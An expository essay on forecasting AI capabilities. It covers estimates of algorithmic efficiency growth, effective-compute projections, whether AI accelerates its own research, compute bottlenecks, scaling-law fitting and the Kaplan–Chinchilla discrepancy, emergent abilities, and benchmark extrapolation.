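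## Measuring and projecting algorithmic progress

Researchers mostly infer algorithmic progress from the growth in performance that compute and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way economists measure technology, which is to subtract the contribution of workers and machines from growth in output. The unexplained growth in performance also includes errors in the compute estimates and any influence the researcher left out.

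### Matching an old result with less compute

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a past result and find how little compute is needed to match it today. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP used in training.

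By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much arithmetic per pass. Over those seven years, efficiency grew about 1.7× a year, doubling every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown give no confidence interval for their 44× estimate, which depends on details of the training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have cut the gain to 30×. Changing the newer models' learning-rate decay schedules often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

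This comparison is between two real training runs, so it needs no statistical model. However, it only measures how little compute developers need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of the field's progress.

### What compute and data leave unexplained

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws to results on the same image test. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

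In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law and let parameters and tokens become more valuable over time, each at a constant rate. They estimated algorithmic progress from the rates that best fit the models' errors. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add. If better algorithms doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and of a token every 12, they would halve the compute needed for the same performance every 8 months.

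The estimated halving time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which equals efficiency growth of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

New algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate by regression. The method also attributes gains from better training data to algorithms, and it excludes post-training. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×.

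### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scored models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, then estimated algorithmic progress from the scores in three steps:

1. Take a family of models with the same algorithms and data but different sizes, and measure how much the score rises with the logarithm of compute. Call this slope k.
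2. Use k to subtract compute's contribution from the scores of the leading models.
3. Measure how fast the remainder rises each year, and convert it into compute with the formula: efficiency gain = e^(yearly rise ÷ k).

Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168 and the remainder rose by 0.297 a year, which gives growth of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6× a year.

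Estimates range from 1× to 50× a year, mostly because the slope is so uncertain. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 leads to an estimate of 4×, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 leads to 20×. A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways, because it implies that algorithms account for more of the improvement and that each point of improvement is equivalent to more compute. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed and were suspicious of its result.

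Efficiency grew about 9× a year among the models that did best for the compute they used, as opposed to those with the highest scores. Estimates of this growth ranged from 3× to 40× a year.

### Removing one innovation at a time

A fourth method is to test innovations by experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small modern Transformer, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

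The gains also overlapped. Together, the changes made the modern Transformer 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenization brings the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The part of the error that training can remove scales with compute C as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted curves put this advantage at about 15×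 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and roughly 3,000× at 10²² FLOP.

The Chinchilla rule also helps more at larger scale. The rule it replaced, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into data. The waste grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

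One estimate puts the total gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would provide.

Cunningham and colleagues say this work shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range tested, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is much less certain. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, so the curves extend nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. The models also had a context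 of only 128 tokens, which may hide some of the Transformer's strength with long texts.

### Why the estimates differ

This table converts all the results to yearly rates. The range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from changing the exponents and isn't a confidence interval.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Efficiency growth a year | Range | Counts post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on images | 1.7× | None given | No |
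| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error on text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error on text | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, highest scores | Score across benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best for their compute | Score across benchmarks | 9× | 3× to 40× | Yes |

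Including post-training could account for much of the gap between the text-based and benchmark-based estimates. The roughly tenfold saving from reasoning training multiplies annual growth by 3.2 if spread over two years, for example from 3× to 9.5×, but by only 1.3 if spread over nine. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates that cover both pre-training and post-training, 3.5× and 10× a year, so estimates that include post-training aren't always high.

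Estimates also depend on whether they measure developers catching up to the frontier or advancing it. A developer that is catching up knows the result is possible and can distil the model it is trying to match, which makes its training look more efficient than it was. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025 for this reason. A comparison of just two models can also give an implausibly high rate. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with 1/86 of the compute, which extrapolates to a gain of about 7,400× a year.

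The benchmark estimates depend heavily on how much a given increase in compute improves capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. On that slope, the recent gain of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 8.6× a year. If training compute grew 5× a year, algorithms contributed only 1.7×. But their slope comes from comparing models of different dates, and later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope probably overstates the effect of compute. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem but leaves only twelve models.

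Finally, if some gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new. Its algorithms improve 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they don't improve relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as that baseline.

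A reasonable central range for forecasting the most capable models is algorithmic progress of 3× to 6× a year, where the lower end covers only pre-training. Forecasting how soon smaller companies will match today's best models requires a catch-up rate, which is probably higher.

### Why effective compute can mislead

If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year with efficiency growth of 3×, and 30× a year with efficiency growth of 6×. After five years, effective compute will have grown about 760,000-fold in the first case and 24 million-fold in the second, a 32-fold difference. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, a factor of 32 corresponds to about 22 points on the index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

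*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, projects effective compute by multiplying annual growth of 1.5× from cheaper computing, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms. It rounds the product, 11.25×, down to 10× and considers what would happen if that rate lasted a decade, which would make effective compute 10 billion times larger. The report warns that each factor is uncertain. Multiplying them also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to compute.

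They attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements, which would support that assumption. But Gundlach and colleagues found that in language models, the switch to Transformers alone provided 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show what is at stake. Let C be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. The usual assumption is:

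C = A × T

In an extreme version of scale dependence, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is already larger than compute, T. Capability, C, then equals T², so ten times the compute gives a hundred times the capability. A researcher who assumes the first model and divides C by T will conclude that algorithms became ten times better, even if there were no new algorithms. This apparent progress stops if compute stops growing.

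The two assumptions can fit the same history but give very different forecasts. Suppose compute has grown 5× a year and measured efficiency 3×. Efficiency might keep growing 3× a year regardless of compute, or it might depend entirely on compute, rising in proportion to compute to the power 0.68, which also gives 3× when compute grows 5×. The forecasts diverge when growth in compute slows, for example to the 1.4× a year that Nesov expects once budgets stop growing.

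| Growth in training compute | Effective compute after five years, if efficiency grows 3× a year regardless | Effective compute after five years, if efficiency depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 760,000-fold | 760,000-fold |
| 1.4× a year | 1,300-fold | 17-fold |

Multiplying the two rates is therefore fairly safe while compute keeps growing at its past rate, but it could greatly overstate progress if that growth slows. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should calculate both columns, because actual progress will probably fall between them.

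The lower figure may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic labs already do.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

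AI systems now do part of the research that improves algorithms, which could make efficiency grow faster than in the past. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures that AI companies published in 2026:

- Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card estimated that the company's models made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
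- In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.
- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures algorithmic efficiency. Lines of code and spending on coding models are inputs to research, and people often misjudge their own productivity. In a METR survey of technical workers, self-reported gains were only 1.4× to 2×. The growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies would be much better evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish it, among other data.

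Even a real speed-up might not sustain itself, because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of research effort. AI can keep progress accelerating without more people or chips only if each doubling of efficiency improves the models enough to more than double research effort.

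On their slope, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. For that to double research effort, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the models made research four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by nearly half, which is less than the doubling required.

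The result is tentative and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But the 9% estimate is an average since early 2025, and the benefit per point seems to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grew 6× a year instead of 3×, the threshold would fall to about 9%, matching the estimate. However, the 6× figure comes from a study in which added compute raises capability less than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and using that study's slope as well would raise the threshold again.

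A METR experiment also suggests that AI research agents run out of easy improvements quickly. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-studied task, so they may not apply to the more open-ended work of designing new algorithms.

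### The argument over experiments

AI can supply more researchers, but testing their ideas takes compute. Epoch AI has argued that this would soon stop progress from accelerating through software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates the objection with a formula economists use for production:

speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

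K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Set K at 1 and let the number of AI researchers grow without limit. If ρ is negative, the term with L shrinks to zero, and the speed can't exceed 2^(1 ÷ |ρ|) times its starting level:

| ρ | Maximum speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |

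Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in that field, but the results were inconclusive.

Forethought considers a maximum below 10× implausible and expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. Its objections to the manufacturing estimate include:

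- Economists measured ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- The estimates cover hiring more workers, not replacing them with smarter or faster ones.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that fixed compute limits their number. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world's chips could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

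Scale-dependent progress weakens that answer. If much of the measured progress came from running existing algorithms at larger scale, that progress could continue while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but would stop once the largest runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important innovation may look modest in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so researchers limited to small experiments could miss it. However, the Transformer already had a clear advantage in their own small experiments.

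Forethought puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10–40%, despite the limits on compute. It defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, without new hardware. That definition assumes better algorithms can fully replace chips. In the extreme model, where capability can't exceed T², an increase of that size would be impossible once algorithms had outgrown the available compute.

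## From more compute to better test results

To forecast performance from projected compute and data, researchers first use a scaling law to estimate how well a larger model will predict text. This works fairly well over a limited range, but predicting the model's score on a particular test is much harder.

### The formula

Developers measure prediction error as "loss". For every token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss at the end of pre-training as

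L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

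Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These values give the following losses for two DeepMind models that used about the same compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

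The difference in loss is small, but a developer who split compute well between parameters and tokens could match Gopher with about 43% of the compute Gopher used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

With the best split, the two penalties together shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), which is −0.178 here. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. A model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of about 1.89.

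### Fitting and extrapolating it

1. Train many small models with different combinations of N and D, and record their final losses. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.
2. Pick starting values for the five unknown numbers, and have a computer adjust them until the predicted losses match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Researchers usually compare logarithms and give large misses less weight than least squares would, so that a few failed runs don't dominate.
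3. Repeat from many starting points, because the adjustment can get stuck in a poor solution. The standard grid has 4,500.
4. Keep the best fit and insert the N and D of the planned model.

Many different curves can pass this procedure. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's fit. When extended to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If compute grows 5× a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years.

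Some of the spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation doesn't always remove the spread. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

Small errors in loss become large errors in compute because the curve of loss against compute flattens. Based on numbers from Besiroglu and colleagues, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes 1.45 times the compute at Chinchilla's scale and about three times the compute at 300 times that scale.

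The choice of formula matters too. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, both formulas explained at least 99.5% of the variation in loss and had about the same error in the farthest extrapolation. When researchers fitted the formulas to only a sparser, L-shaped selection of those runs, the alternative reduced that error by 84%.

### How two laboratories got different answers

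*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known extrapolation error in this field. The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute would train a model 155 times larger on 6.5 times as much text.

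Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size and amount of training data each grow with compute raised to a power close to 0.5, so a developer with 1,000 times more compute should increase each about 32-fold. By then, several companies had trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla tested the new rule using nearly 200 times the largest compute budget in one of the experiments behind it. It beat Gopher on nearly every task.

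Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the new rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for those the size of PaLM.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warm-up and then lower it, and Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They began with the older settings and corrected them one at a time:

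| Change | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 to 0.52 |

(Kaplan's group had measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, which is why the first row is above 0.73.)

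The suspected cause turned out to matter little, and the other three problems all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer missed about 10% of the compute for the largest models but about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. The batches were so large that small models took only a few hundred steps. Because these errors were largest at one end of the range, they changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolating the line magnified the error.

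The fit itself showed no sign of this. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result, the line explained at least 99.8% of the variation, and the 95% intervals for the exponent were far from 0.5.

### What the replication found

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake, in the third of their three methods, which was to fit the formula. The other two supported the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original fit matched the data poorly.

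There were two reasons. The optimiser stopped too early because the researchers had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, and the smaller number made the software treat the fit as finished. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

Under the original fit, the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio changes with compute, C, as C^((α − β) ÷ (α + β)). With 1,000 times more compute, the best ratio would be about 130 under the original fit and about 17 under the corrected fit.

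The published interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, should have raised suspicion. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was roughly 50 times wider. B is still very uncertain in their fit, with an estimate of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293.

Chinchilla succeeded because its design agreed with the two sound methods. A forecaster who used only the paper's formula would have carried its error into their forecasts.

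### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. One was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted L = aC^b + c to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the part of the loss that training can't remove. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

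The second prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, using the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. A small model may fail a hard problem thousands of times, which doesn't reveal whether its pass rate is one in ten thousand or one in a million. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

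A factor of 10,000 equals 5.7 years of growth at 5× a year, so this is impressive evidence that loss is predictable. But OpenAI's small models used the same methods as GPT-4, and the company knew how much compute the large run would get. An outsider forecasting the models of 2030 knows neither the methods nor the compute. The excluded problems are also the kind that matter most to somebody asking what a new model will be able to do for the first time. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

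### Smooth loss and abrupt scores

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. At 99% a step, it succeeds 60% of the time. In this table, every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step, which is an invented but smooth improvement:

| Compute | Error per step | Success on the whole task | −ln(success) |
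|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 10× | 10% | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 100× | 5% | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 28% | 1.3 |
| 10,000× | 1.25% | 53% | 0.6 |

Someone who saw only the first two success rates would probably conclude that scale doesn't help. The last column roughly halves each time, which is why OpenAI worked with logarithms. A small test can also miss the early progress. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of answering none of 100 questions correctly.

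A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the test records only whether it exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes to the probability that models place on wrong choices. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but the most probable wrong answer rises from 25% to 35%, the model's score on that question is still zero.

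### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from smaller models. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of adding multi-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with 100 million to 13 billion parameters performed at about chance, and performance jumped in larger models.

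Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent emergent abilities to the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they used a metric that gives partial credit, larger models got steadily more of the digits right, according to Quanta Magazine. They also found no emergent abilities under most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

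The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes how they counted. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met their threshold for emergence, though most people would call that a jump. The survey also lists tasks where it finds that jumps remain under any metric, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

Two experiments tested the argument more directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at different stages of training. Performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even on two continuous measures, including the probability given to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that learned addition from different random starting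 points. On longer sums, their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous measure. If frontier training behaves this way, the average over many runs could improve smoothly, but the single run a developer usually pays for would either acquire a skill or not.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump on a chart doesn't prove a jump in the model, and that many reported jumps came from how the models were scored. Wei's warning still matters in practice, because people who need a correct sum or a working program often have no use for partial credit, and small models' exact scores may give no indication of when larger ones will succeed. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it is found before the jump and the forecaster knows what level the real task requires. A loss threshold is also useful for forecasting only if it is known in advance,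 and so far researchers have found such thresholds by looking at models that had already crossed them.

### How well researchers can predict test scores

A model's average score over many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated scores across one order of magnitude of compute, which is about 1.4 years of progress if compute grows 5× a year. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

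Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published scores for about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. They summarised each model's scores as a few general abilities, which rise with the logarithm of compute at a different rate in each model family. They then used S-shaped curves to relate these abilities to performance on harder tests. The method predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. Predicting one test from others is easier than predicting it from compute alone, because the other scores already reflect the quality of a developer's data and algorithms. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster still has to project those scores.

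*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. This doesn't contradict Owen's 6 points, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average. But a forecaster interested in one dangerous or valuable skill can't expect the same accuracy as for an aggregate score.

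Some researchers let the curve bend. With one bend, the formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1 ÷ f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here x is compute or another measure of scale, and y is the error. Well below x = d, the error above its floor a falls as x^(−c₀), and well above d, it falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The number f controls how gradual the bend is. The formula can describe slow starts, sudden improvements and even errors that rise before they fall. But each bend adds three numbers to estimate, and the location of a bend that lies entirely beyond the largest model can't be estimated from the data. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple scaling laws can break down, but call them highly predictive over a limited range.

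### Reinforcement learning and answer-time compute

Scaling laws for pre-training leave out the gains from post-training and from using more compute for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from these techniques. The gains were especially large in mathematics, software engineering and science. Larger pre-training runs also continued to help, so a forecaster has to account for all three sources of progress.

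Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because its usual measure is the share of tasks solved, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve:

pass rate = R + (P − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

R is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, P is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness. If R is 20%, P is 80% and s is 1, the pass rate is 50% at C = M, 74.5% with ten times that compute and 79.4% with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 24.5 points and the second adds fewer than 5.

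"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Some training choices changed the score at which a model levelled off, while others mostly changed how quickly it approached that score. A method that leads in a short test can therefore lose in a long run. The paper's most successful forecast used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its result at 100,000, a twofold extrapolation, compared with 10,000-fold for GPT-4's loss. The forecast was of scores on problems like those in training, and much less is known about how far such gains carry over to other tasks.

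The simplest way to use more compute at answer time is to attempt each problem repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate over a whole test falls more slowly because the hardest problems remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) uses this to explain why average results often follow a power law. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate would be 1 ÷ (k + 1). Ten attempts would then leave 9% of problems unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every problem had p = 50%.

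These figures assume somebody can recognise the correct attempt, so extra attempts may help much less with an essay or a business plan than with a proof. Longer reasoning within a single attempt doesn't follow this formula, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

The gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts also overlap. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 20%. That is 20 times higher, but the chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts becomes only 1.6 times higher. A forecaster who measured each gain separately and multiplied them would count much of the same improvement twice.

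## Extrapolating capability scores directly

A forecaster can also plot test results against release dates and extend the line. This avoids having to estimate the training compute of closed models, the efficiency of their algorithms and the effect of both on scores. It also includes gains that don't show up in training compute, such as those from longer reasoning at answer time.

The drawback is that a trend line through test scores doesn't show why they rose. Extending it assumes that compute, data and algorithms will keep improving at roughly their past pace. If companies stopped raising their budgets in 2028, a projection built from inputs would slow down that year, but a line through test scores would keep rising until new scores fell below it. The method also needs a test whose scores stay meaningful for years, which is hard to find.

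### Why one benchmark makes a poor series

Any single test can distinguish models only over a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

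Those two scores come from different versions of the test. The first is from a version with 50 problems, and the second is from *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version with 43 problems that Epoch AI released in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an answer key is wrong, correct solutions count as failures, so fixing it can raise a model's score even though the model hasn't changed.

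Test conditions can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra got two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score used the Foundation's standard harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and passes back its actions. The higher score used a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A forecaster who used 99.9% as the next data point would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

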